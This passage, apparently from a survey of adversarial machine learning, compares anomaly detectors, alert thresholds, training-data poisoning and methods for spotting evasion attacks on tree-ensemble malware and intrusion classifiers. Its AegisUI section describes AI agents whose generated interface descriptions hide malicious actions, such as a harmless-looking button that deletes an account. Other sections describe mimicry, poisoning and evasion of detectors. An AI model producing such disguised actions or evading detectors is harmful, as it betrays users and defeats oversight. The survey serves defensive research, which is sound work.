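Robust training and cost-based rules both depend on defenders predicting what attackers will change. Supporters of alerting start instead from defenders' own ordinary files and traffic, which defenders can observe directly. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that normal operation in water plants and factories is repetitive and usually easier to record than a wide range of attacks.

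An alert also commits the defender to less than a verdict does. The gateway can hold an unusual PDF until a sandbox runs it or an analyst checks it, so a mistake may delay an invoice instead of losing it. Alerting depends on a good anomaly score, and three common detectors compute one in quite different ways.

### Isolation forests

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed a tree ensemble that needs no labels. Its trees split the data at random, and the method relies on the fact that random splits tend to separate unusual points from the rest sooner than ordinary ones. It works as follows:

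1. Take a random sample of the training data, often 256 points.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a threshold at random between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Divide the points at the threshold, and keep splitting each side in the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Build many such trees. For an input x, count the splits on its path through each tree, and average the counts.

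The anomaly score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)),

where E[h(x)] is the average path length and n is the sample size. The term c(n) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n is a typical path length for n points, which makes scores from different sample sizes comparable. A score near 1 means that a few splits isolate the input, and a score well below 0.5 means that it sits among many similar points.

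Suppose seven PDFs contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 embedded objects. The first threshold falls at random between 1 and 9, so it has a 3 in 8 chance of landing between 6 and 9 and isolating the last file. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the expected path length with a single feature. By that formula, isolating the file with nine objects takes 1.88 splits on average and isolating the file with four takes 3.93, which correspond to anomaly scores of 0.66 and 0.42.

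Now suppose the files contain 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 10 and 11 objects. The file with six is again three away from its nearest neighbour, but it lies in the middle, so a tree needs at least two splits to isolate it, one on each side. Its expected path length is 2.90 and its score is 0.53. The files with 1 and 11 objects score 0.56, so the detector ranks them as more unusual than the file with six.

Zheng and colleagues proved that this weakness is general, at least for one feature. For the forest to rank a lone point in the middle as the most unusual, the point needs a gap that grows with the square root of the number of normal points. They found that their formula doesn't extend to several features, and that it fails even for four points with two features. Pelletier (2024) proved in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that the method is effective at finding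 geometrically isolated points, but attackers have no reason to produce such points if they can avoid it.

### Local outlier factor

*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Its example has a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100 and two outliers, one of which lies just outside the tight cluster. Any rule based on distance alone that flags this outlier also flags many points in the loose cluster, because they are just as far from their own neighbours. Files can form such clusters too. One accounting program may produce nearly identical invoices, while brochures vary widely, so a small difference is suspicious in an invoice but not in a brochure.

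The calculation for a point p uses its k nearest neighbours:

1. For each neighbour o, take the distance from p to o or the distance from o to its own kth nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. This is the reachability distance, and it stops tiny differences between very close points from distorting the result.
2. Average these distances. The local density of p, written lrd(p), is 1 divided by that average.
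3. Divide each neighbour's local density by that of p, and average the ratios. The result is the local outlier factor.

In the second set of PDFs, with k = 2, the nearest neighbours of the file with six objects are the files with three and nine. Both differ from it by three objects, so its local density is 1/3. Each neighbour has a local density of 2/3, so the file's local outlier factor is 2. The other six files score between 0.88 and 1.33, so this method picks out the file that the isolation forest ranked as less unusual than the ones at the edges. Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside a tight cluster always score close to 1.

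### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. If the training data are all benign, the network learns the regularities of benign inputs and tends to rebuild anything else badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error,

(1/d) · Σ (x_j − x̂_j)²,

where d is the number of features, x_j is the original value of feature j and x̂_j is the rebuilt one.

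Suppose file size rises steadily with page count in ordinary PDFs. The network can then store one number and recover both features from it. For a two-page PDF as large as a typical 300-page one, it would recover the wrong size, the wrong page count or both, even though each value is common on its own.

### Setting the alert threshold

None of these scores determines when to raise an alert. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) shows one way to decide. It studies AI agents that generate user interfaces by sending a structured description of buttons, forms and data displays to a program that draws them. A description can be technically valid but malicious. For example, a button labelled "View invoice" might delete the user's account.

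The researchers generated 3,000 benign descriptions and made 1,000 malicious ones by altering benign ones. They reduced each description to 18 features, such as the number of components, how deeply the components are nested and the share with a harmless label but a risky action. Their autoencoder compresses the 18 features to eight numbers. A version with four rebuilt benign inputs so badly that it raised too many false alarms, while one with 16 also rebuilt the attacks well.

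The autoencoder was trained on 2,400 benign descriptions. Its alert threshold was 0.0874, the 95th percentile of its errors on them, so about 5% of the training descriptions would trigger an alert. The false positive rate on new benign descriptions was slightly higher, at 6.5%. The table compares the autoencoder with an isolation forest and with a random forest trained on labelled attacks.

| Detector | Training data | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 |
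|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | benign and malicious, no labels | 87 | 28 |
| Autoencoder | benign only | 147 | 39 |
| Random forest | benign and malicious, with labels | 148 | 3 |

The autoencoder was trained without any examples of attacks, yet it caught almost as many as the random forest, though it raised 13 times as many false alarms. Uddin and Hajira consider this the more practical result, because the operator of a new system has benign data from the first day but no history of attacks.

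The isolation forest missed more than half of the attacks. Uddin and Hajira explain that it mainly catches extreme points, and that some attacks stay inside the range of normal data. An attacker who changes the hidden action of one button does not change the number of components or their nesting. The feature for mismatched buttons is a share of all components, so one bad button among 20 raises it by only 0.05. Random splits are therefore unlikely to separate the malicious description from benign ones early.

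The isolation forest may also have done poorly partly because a quarter of the descriptions in its training data were malicious, while the autoencoder was trained only on benign ones. The features matter too, since even the random forest did worst on attacks that changed a few buttons. All the data were synthetic, and Uddin and Hajira did not test the detectors against attackers who tried to evade them.

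### When almost every alert is false

A false positive rate of a few percent can make most alerts false in real traffic, where attacks are rare. The same rate looks tolerable in a test where a quarter of the inputs are malicious. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 events are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 benign events), so only about 1% of its alerts are real.

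In general, if a share p of events is malicious, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

People who overlook p commit the base-rate fallacy by assuming that an alert from a "99% accurate" detector is probably right. The table shows how the result changes with D and F for the same million events.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
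|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Lowering the false positive rate makes a very large difference, while catching every attack makes almost none. Axelsson (1999) estimated that intrusion detectors need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, as in the last row, and warned that this might be unattainable. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes false alarms as the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

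By this standard, the autoencoder in *AegisUI* is far from ready to run unattended. In the test, 79% of its alerts were real. With the same error rates on the million events above, it would raise about 74 true alerts and 65,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 900 would be real. Uddin and Hajira accept its 6.5% false positive rate for a trial period in which the system only logs alerts, but they expect friction if the system blocks what it flags.

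Analysts can rank alerts by anomaly score. A team with time for 100 alerts a day can investigate the 100 with the highest scores, and the detector is useful if enough of those are real attacks. However, an attack that only just crosses the alert threshold will rank near the bottom, below thousands of unusual but harmless events.

A second check can be slower and use more computing power, since it handles only what the detector flags. Suppose a sandbox examines the 10,098 alerts from the example and also catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 98 attacks and 100 harmless events, so about half of the remaining alerts would be real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both checks flag the same harmless events, such as a new accounting program running, the second removes fewer false alarms.

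Defenders can also combine signals, for example by alerting only when two detectors agree or when the same account triggers several alerts. This can reduce false alarms, but if two detectors must agree, an attacker needs to evade only one of them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alert, which is costly, and ignoring alerts, which makes the detector useless.

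Evidence on how analysts cope is mostly anecdotal. In the O'Reilly article *Suppressing false alerts in data security*, Siva Kumar (2015) describes on-call engineers "inundated" with false alerts from commercial monitoring systems, and proposes more faithful logging and more finely tuned detectors. According to *Intrusion Detection*, a set of university lecture slides, frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a system or switch it off. Neither source measures how many real attacks analysts overlook as the number of alerts grows, which a defender would need to know before relying on human review.

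### How attackers answered the early detectors

Some of the earliest anomaly detectors for programs watched system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. These detectors learned which sequences of calls were normal for a program and raised an alert for unfamiliar ones. In 2002, Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* introduced the idea of a mimicry attack, in which an intruder makes malicious activity look like the program's normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto built a framework for judging how well a detector withstands such attacks and used it to defeat a published detector. Later in the decade, blending attacks applied the same idea to network traffic by matching the statistical profile of ordinary packets.

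These attacks showed that a detector constrains only the behaviour it measures. An attacker who knows the measurements can keep the order of system calls or the mix of bytes normal and still do damage. Some designers responded by measuring more, such as the details of each call as well as the order. Others randomised part of the model, so that attackers could no longer predict what would trigger an alert just from knowing a site's normal traffic.

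Such changes made mimicry harder but not impossible. Supporters of alerting can still argue that mimicry restricts what an attacker can do. For example, intruders often can't fully control the opening phase of an attack, and that phase may raise an alert even if everything after it looks normal.

### Attacks in the training data

Attackers can also change what the detector learns as normal. A company may collect "normal" traffic from its own network when some machines are already infected, and attack records can slip into an archive through missing labels or carelessly merged files. The detector then learns to treat those attacks as normal.

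Ozbek and colleagues tested 11 detectors on records from a water-treatment test plant subjected to staged attacks. The data contained 449,919 records with 44 features each, and 12% of the records came from attacks. They trained each detector on normal records, then retrained it after tainting the training data in one of three ways: adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records closest to the average normal one, or adding random noise to some of the normal records. The tainted data amounted to between 1% and 10% of the original training set.

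The table shows eight of the detectors, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest loss across all kinds and amounts of tainting.

| Detector | Basis of the score | F1, clean training data | Attacks missed, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | density compared with 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based (ABOD) | spread of the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
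| Autoencoder | reconstruction error | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbour (KNN) | distance to the fifth-nearest point | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal components (PCA) | error after compression to a few weighted sums | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram (HBOS) | rarity of each feature's value | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
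| Isolation forest | average path length | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

The three detectors that compare an input with a handful of neighbours were among the best on clean data but lost the most when the training set contained attacks. When random attack records made up 1% of the training set, the F1 of the local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to about 0.40, and that of the angle-based detector fell from 0.874 to about 0.31. The nearest-neighbour detector, for example, measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training point, so five records from one attack can be enough to make the next similar attack look normal.

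The isolation forest performed no worse when 1% of its training data was tainted. At that rate, a sample of 256 points contains only two or three attack records on average, and these probably remain about as easy to isolate as before. But this stability has limited value, because the forest missed 42% of attacks even with clean training data. Teams that don't trust their data might accept its lower but steadier performance, but others would choose a different detector. Ozbek and colleagues favour principal components and the one-class support vector machine as a compromise.

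Adding noise to normal records had little effect on any detector, though the researchers tested only one noise level. The experiment may also understate the danger because it did not include attackers who choose records to do the most damage to a particular detector, and because the researchers set every alert threshold with clean, labelled data, which a team with a tainted archive may not have.

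A similar loss occurs with network traffic. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) used a neural network that places normal inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. When attacks made up 10% of the training data, F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.590 on one of three datasets and by less than 0.05 on the other two.

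Their remedy relies on infections usually affecting only some devices. In their simulation, each of 100 network gateways trains a copy of the model on its own traffic and sends the changes to a central server. After a warm-up period, the server sorts the copies into two groups by their distance from the shared model and leaves out the farther group. This raised F1 on the worst-affected dataset from 0.590 to 0.823. The method would fail if most gateways had infected devices behind them, because the clean copies would then be the unusual ones. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the best F1 that any threshold could achieve.

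### A score with a provable limit

Even with clean training data, an attacker can adjust a file until its anomaly score drops below the alert threshold. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much a small change can lower the score of its detector, TCCM.

Flow matching is a way to train generative models. A neural network learns a field of arrows that carries points from one distribution to another. TCCM simplifies this by carrying all normal points to a single place, the origin. The arrow from a point z to the origin is −z, so the network f learns to output −z for every normal input z. The anomaly score is the length of the error:

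S(z) = ‖f(z) + z‖.

If a normal input is (1, 2) and the network outputs (−0.9, −2.1), the error is their sum, (0.1, −0.1), and the score is its length, 0.14. An unfamiliar input is likely to produce a larger error. The error has one entry for each feature, so an analyst can see which features caused an alert. When the researchers trained TCCM on images of the digit 1 and showed it a 7, the largest errors were along the 7's extra horizontal stroke.

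Li and colleagues compared TCCM with 44 other detectors on 47 public datasets, and it had the best average rank by two standard measures of accuracy. TCCM scored the largest dataset in 1.5 seconds, while the second-ranked method took more than 13 hours.

The guarantee relies on a number L, which limits how quickly the network's output can change. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their outputs differ by at most L · r. The score adds the input itself to the output, and the input changes by r, so

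|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ (L + 1) · ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose the alert threshold is 2, a malicious file scores 5, and L is 2. To avoid an alert, the attacker has to lower the score by 3, which requires a change of at least 3/(2 + 1) = 1 in straight-line distance. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole model. The bound also limits how far an attacker can raise the score of a harmless file to flood analysts with false alarms.

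The strength of the guarantee depends on L. Any network of this type has a finite L, but if L were 29 instead of 2, a change of 0.1 might be enough. Li and colleagues suggest training techniques that keep L low, but the proof doesn't specify its value. L can't fall far below 1, because the output for normal data has to change about as fast as the input.

The bound also offers no protection if the malicious file scores below the threshold from the start. And it measures change as a straight-line distance that treats all features alike, so it has the same weakness as a uniform box in robust training.

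## The case for alerts from the classifier's own trees

Supporters of this kind of alerting monitor the classifier's trees instead of the data, arguing that an input can look normal and still reach an unusual combination of leaves. An evasive file may look ordinary to an anomaly detector because the attacker has changed so little. But the change still has to flip the classifier's verdict, which usually means sending the file to different leaves in many of the trees.

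Even a small ensemble can have far more possible routes (combinations of leaves, one from each tree) than training examples. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) trained boosted trees on housing data with 20,600 records and eight features. Six trees allowed 62,248 routes, and eight trees allowed 385,214. Even if every record took a different route, the training data would cover only about 5% of the routes through eight trees. An attacker who searches for a small change that flips the verdict may well end up on a route that no training example took.

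### When the trees disagree

The simplest warning sign is a split vote. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, measured how far the trees in a random forest agree with the formula

A = 2|v − 0.5|,

where v is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Agreement is 1 if the vote is unanimous and 0 if it is evenly split. If 80% of the trees vote "malicious", A is 0.6, and if 49% do, A is 0.02. An ordinary forest would classify the second file as benign, just as if every tree had voted that way. Smutz and Stavrou instead label a file "uncertain" if A is below 0.5, which means that between 25% and 75% of the trees vote "malicious". They reason that trees tend to agree on files that resemble the training data, but extrapolate in different ways when a file does not.

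They tested the idea on PDFrate, a PDF malware detector with 1,000 trees and 202 features. The Contagio version was trained on a public collection of 10,000 files. The University version was trained on more than 100,000 files, and its exact training set is not public.

The attacks came from an earlier study by Šrndić and Laskov, who added decoy features to 100 malicious PDFs to make them resemble benign ones. The simulated attacker always knew which kinds of features PDFrate used, and sometimes knew more. The table shows how the Contagio model scored the altered files.

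| What the attacker knew | Confidently benign (up to 25% of votes) | Uncertain, 25–50% | Uncertain, 50–75% | Confidently malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 | 70 | 26 | 2 |
| Features and type of classifier | 7 | 78 | 15 | 0 |
| Features and training data | 10 | 64 | 26 | 0 |
| All three | 33 | 62 | 5 | 0 |

Before the changes, the model had confidently classified all 100 files as malicious. With the usual threshold of 50%, between 72 and 95 of the altered files would have passed as benign. The uncertain label reduced that to between 2 and 33. The attacker did best when they knew all three parts and could test changes on a near-identical copy of PDFrate. But Šrndić and Laskov designed the attack before the uncertain label existed, so these results don't cover an attacker who adapts to it by aiming for a score below 25%.

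Maiorca and colleagues had taken the opposite approach, reverse mimicry, which hides malicious content inside a benign PDF and changes as little else as possible. Smutz and Stavrou tested 100 of these files for each kind of hidden content. A file counts as flagged in the table if the model labelled it uncertain or malicious.

| Hidden content | Contagio: confidently benign | Contagio: flagged | University: confidently benign | University: flagged |
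|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 77 | 23 | 0 | 100 |
| JavaScript | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Another PDF | 93 | 7 | 81 | 19 |

The Contagio model confidently classified two-thirds of the files as benign. The University model did much better, but still missed most of the PDFs hidden inside other PDFs, because PDFrate's features did not cover the hidden file. Disagreement among trees can't reveal an attack that doesn't affect the features they use. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden file and scored it separately, 97.6% of the Contagio trees and all of the University trees voted "malicious".

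### A lower threshold under another name

If every uncertain file raises an alert, the detector flags all files that more than 25% of the trees vote malicious. An ordinary forest would flag the same files with an alarm threshold of 25% instead of 50%. Smutz and Stavrou accept that some operators will use their method only to adjust the threshold.

The drawback is more false alarms. Smutz and Stavrou collected 100,000 PDFs from monitored web and email traffic. Antivirus scans months later identified 273 of them as malicious, leaving 99,727 benign files. The results below are calculated from their counts.

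| Model | Alarm threshold | Benign files flagged | Share of benign files | Malicious files flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio | 50% | 243 | 0.24% | 273 | 53% |
| Contagio | 25% | 1,651 | 1.66% | 273 | 14% |
| University | 50% | 150 | 0.15% | 273 | 65% |
| University | 25% | 510 | 0.51% | 273 | 35% |

The lower threshold caught no extra malware here, because the majority vote in each model already caught every malicious file. It would help only against evasive files. At a gateway that handles 200,000 harmless PDFs a day, the lower threshold would make the Contagio model flag about 3,300 of them instead of 490.

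The label can still be useful if uncertain files get different treatment, such as a sandbox test or quarantine. At ten seconds per file, one sandbox would need about nine hours to examine those 3,300 files. But a defender can also pick out uncertain files by setting two thresholds on any malice score, as some commercial detectors already do.

There is also nothing special about 25%. The next table uses the University model and files altered by an attacker who knew the classifier's type and features but not the University training data.

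| Alarm threshold | Benign files flagged | Altered files that escape, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15% | 84 |
| 40% | 0.25% | 31 |
| 35% | 0.34% | 12 |
| 25% | 0.51% | 7 |
| 10% | 1.30% | 0 |

Lowering the threshold to 35% gives most of the benefit and flags a third fewer benign files than lowering it to 25%. An attacker who knew the threshold could try to push files below it, which could change the last column for any of these settings.

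False positives also matter when comparing this method with other detectors. Smutz and Stavrou trained a forest on Android apps and tested it on malware families left out of training. It labelled an average of 75.2% of each family uncertain and 8.2% malicious, while an existing linear detector, Drebin, caught 50.6%. However, in the ordinary tests the forest also labelled about 4.9% of benign apps uncertain or malicious, compared with a false positive rate of about 1% for Drebin. Part of the forest's advantage may therefore come from flagging more apps in general.

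### Why the trees need different features

Votes carry little information if all the trees can be fooled in the same way. Smutz and Stavrou used support vector machines (SVMs) to study when disagreement within an ensemble is useful. An attack designed for a single SVM reduced that SVM's average estimated probability of malice to 8.9%. They then built ensembles of 100 SVMs, each with a different random subset of the features.

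| Share of features given to each machine | Benign files passed, of 100 | Evasive files flagged: attacker knew features | Evasive files flagged: attacker also knew training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 94 | 5 | 1 |

When each machine had 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged nearly all the evasive files and passed most of the benign ones. When each machine had all the features but a different random sample of the training files, the ensembles flagged no evasive files. Smutz and Stavrou conclude that an attacker facing many small feature subsets has to imitate benign files much more completely.

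The useful range is narrow, though. At 12.5% the protection almost disappeared, and at 5% the ensemble flagged nearly every benign file. The attack also targeted a single machine, so these results don't show how well the ensemble would withstand an attack designed for it.

Random forests already choose each split from a random subset of features, but useful features can still dominate. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) reports that a few features appeared in most trees of an ordinary forest, which made them easy targets. Its remedy is to penalise features that appear too often. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that evasive inputs tend to change a small and consistent set of features. An attacker may therefore be able to change the output of many trees by altering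 the same few features, and a forest of 1,000 trees may be much less diverse than its size suggests.

### Learning from uncertain files

Defenders can also use uncertain files to find out which examples the training set lacks. Smutz and Stavrou used the Contagio model to score a separate batch of 10,000 PDFs from the same network, and 200 of them received more than 25% of the votes. They added these 200 files to the training set with their correct labels, then compared the result with that of adding randomly chosen files or the whole batch.

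| Files added to the Contagio training set | Benign files above 25% of votes, of 99,727 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,651 |
| 2,500 chosen at random | 395 |
| 7,500 chosen at random | 225 |
| 200 flagged files | 221 |
| All 10,000 | 187 |

Labelling 200 flagged files was about as useful as labelling 7,500 random ones, and it reduced the share of benign files flagged from 1.66% to 0.22%. At that rate, more than half of the alerts would be real. Retraining moved 14 of the 273 malicious files below 50% of the votes, but they stayed above 25%, so a detector that alerted on uncertain files would still catch them.

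The share of uncertain files also gives a rough warning that a model has become unreliable, without anyone having to label new files. In *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, Smutz and Stavrou (2015) tested both PDFrate models on a year of VirusTotal files, with 500 benign and 500 malicious files from each month.

| Model | Uncertain files | Errors at a 50% threshold | Malware missed at 50% | Malware still confidently benign |
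|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 3.7% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Contagio | 18.9% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 14.0% |

The older Contagio model made many more errors and was uncertain much more often. It also confidently classified 14% of the malware as benign, although the researchers saw no sign that malware writers were trying to evade PDFrate. A low rate of uncertain results is therefore only weak reassurance, because malware that the trees confidently classify as benign does not raise it.

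### A list of leaves

The votes record only the class each tree predicted, so two files can receive the same votes after reaching quite different leaves. Devos and colleagues instead record which leaf an input reaches in each tree, and they call the full list its output configuration.

Their detector compares a new input's list with those of correctly classified training inputs that have the same predicted label. The Hamming distance between two lists is the number of trees in which their leaves differ. The OC-score is the distance to the nearest list:

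OC-score(x) = min over x′ in R of [number of trees in which x and x′ reach different leaves],

where R is the set of correctly classified training inputs with the label that the ensemble predicts for x. A high score suggests an attack.

Suppose the gateway's classifier has four trees. In each tree, leaves A and B vote "benign", and leaf C votes "malicious". Invoices usually reach the A leaves and brochures the B leaves.

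| File | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training invoice | A | A | A | A |
| Training invoice with a logo | A | A | A | B |
| Training brochure | B | B | B | B |
| New invoice | A | A | B | A |
| Altered malicious file | A | B | B | A |

The new invoice differs from the first training invoice in one tree, so its OC-score is 1. The altered file differs from the three training files in two, three and two trees, so its score is 2. An alert for any score above 1 would flag only the altered file. An alert based on vote counts would miss it, because all four trees vote "benign" and A is 1.

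The comparison uses only training inputs with the predicted label because a malicious file that has just crossed the boundary may still share most of its leaves with other malware. Including that malware in the comparison could lower the file's score.

Devos and colleagues tested whether attacks change the leaves an input reaches more than other changes do. They altered test inputs to flip the classifier's verdict, then made random changes of the same L∞ size to the same number of features. The attacks generally changed many more leaves. The difference was smaller on data with few features, where a random change is more likely to affect a feature that many trees use.

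### Comparing the alerts

The 2022 experiments used boosted trees, ordinary random forests and robustly trained GROOT forests on eight datasets. For each combination of ensemble and dataset, the researchers made three sets of 500 evasive inputs. The first set used the smallest change, measured by L∞, that flipped each verdict. The other two allowed changes of up to two and five times the median of those smallest changes. The researchers then tested how well the detectors separated the evasive inputs from ordinary test inputs, usually 2,500 of them.

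One competing detector was ambiguity, defined as

1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the ensemble's predicted probability of the positive class. If p is the share of votes for "malicious", this equals 1 − A, so the experiment also tests the idea behind mutual agreement. The other competitors were the isolation forest, the local outlier factor and ML-LOO. ML-LOO, which comes from research on neural networks, sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how much the effects on the prediction vary.

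The OC-score performed best overall. Ambiguity worked well against the smallest changes, which left inputs just across the boundary with probabilities near 0.5, but larger changes could move inputs deep into the wrong class. On a dataset of speech sounds, average ambiguity was 0.017 for ordinary inputs, 0.68 for evasive inputs with the smallest changes and 0.008 for those with the largest. On average, the ensemble was therefore more confident in its wrong answers on the most heavily changed inputs than in its answers on ordinary ones.

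The isolation forest and the local outlier factor had the opposite difficulty, because they look for inputs far from the training data and most of the evasive inputs differed only slightly from the originals. On web spam, the median change needed to evade the boosted trees was 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Devos, Perini and colleagues (2023) revised the experiment in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*. They replaced two datasets, including the one on email spam, which left web spam as the only security dataset. They also used four attack methods, two that produced low-confidence errors and two that produced high-confidence ones. The table gives the average ROC AUC for telling evasive inputs from ordinary ones, where guessing would give 0.5.

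| Detector | Low confidence: boosted | Low: forest | Low: GROOT | High confidence: boosted | High: forest | High: GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

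Ambiguity was slightly better than the OC-score against low-confidence attacks, but only the OC-score worked well against both low- and high-confidence attacks. The anomaly detectors did better on GROOT forests than on the others. Robust training forces an attacker to make larger changes, which are more likely to look unusual. In the 2022 experiments, the median change on web spam was 0.083 for GROOT, about 60 times as large as for boosted trees. Robust training and alerting can therefore support each other, although GROOT's accuracy on web spam was only 0.80, compared with 0.99 for the boosted trees.

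The OC-score is also practical to compute. In 2023, it took less than 0.2 milliseconds per input on six of the eight datasets. Keeping only a tenth of the stored training lists barely affected detection, and on the largest dataset it cut the time by 97%.

These results don't include the number of alerts a security team would have to read. Half of the inputs in the 2023 tests were evasive, and a high ROC AUC doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate at a useful threshold. Devos and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold may be difficult in practice.

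More importantly, none of the attacks was designed to evade the OC-score. They were designed to find the smallest change that flipped the verdict or to make the wrong verdict more confident. An adaptive attacker would also try to match the leaves that benign training inputs reach. Devos and colleagues expect attackers to respond to better defences with better attacks, but they did not test such an attack.

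Their theoretical result doesn't settle the matter either. They proved that evasive inputs have higher OC-scores on average, provided that no two splits in the ensemble are identical and that evasive inputs use unusual lists of leaves. An adaptive attacker would try to break the second assumption.

### Tests on network traffic

Later work raised doubts about that assumption even when the attacker does not adapt. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024) compared the OC-score with GROOT and their own detector, Iceman, on four network traffic datasets.

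Iceman does most of its work before deployment. A verification program examines the area around each correctly classified example and records every region where a change within the budget would produce the wrong verdict. When new traffic arrives, Iceman measures its distance from these regions, giving more weight to features that matter more to the classifier, and treats traffic close to a region as probably altered.

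| Data | Accuracy: GROOT | Accuracy: OC-score | Accuracy: Iceman | False positive rate: GROOT | False positive rate: OC-score | False positive rate: Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service traffic | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Internet-connected devices | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Messages inside a Hyundai | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
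| Messages inside a Ford | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The OC-score failed on two of the four datasets. On the Ford data its ROC AUC was 0.38, so evasive messages usually had more familiar lists of leaves than ordinary ones. Iceman did well on all four datasets and ran 5 to 115 times faster than the OC-score, but it first needed 33 to 155 minutes of preparation per dataset.

Iceman had some advantages in this comparison. The verification program that found its regions also helped generate the attacks, whose budgets were between 0.0001 and 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tuned the alert thresholds of both Iceman and the OC-score to perform best in the experiments, which a defender facing unknown attacks can't do. Their attacker knew the type of model and its features but did not try to avoid Iceman's regions.

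Iceman also ranks alerts for traffic that looks altered. It gives top priority to traffic the classifier labels benign, which it treats as a probable missed attack, and lower priority to traffic labelled malicious, which it treats as a probable false alarm. The lower priority helps when someone disguises harmless traffic as malicious to overwhelm analysts. But an adaptive attacker could try to make a real attack look like one of these false alarms, so that analysts read it last or not at all.

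A year later, *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) reported perfect accuracy for the OC-score on the same Ford data, a much better result than in 2024. The researchers used a forest of 254 trees, up from 25. A larger forest has many more possible routes, so an attack may be more likely to take one that no training example took. But they also changed the attack, developing it against a substitute model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forest size.

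The 2025 paper's main aim was speed. A busy car network can carry 8,929 messages a second, which leaves 112 microseconds for each. The OC-score took about 6,300 microseconds per message on the Ford data and 31,500 on data from a Genesis, because it had to search all the stored lists. The paper's new detector, Maverick, replaces the search with an autoencoder trained on the lists of leaves from correctly classified examples. Maverick raises an alert when the autoencoder rebuilds a list badly. It took 74 and 56 microseconds per message on the two datasets, with almost the same accuracy as the OC-score.

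Its average false positive rate on the Genesis data was about 0.1%, which is low compared with most detectors in this field. On a network at full capacity, that rate would still produce about nine false alerts per second.

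## The case against counting on detection

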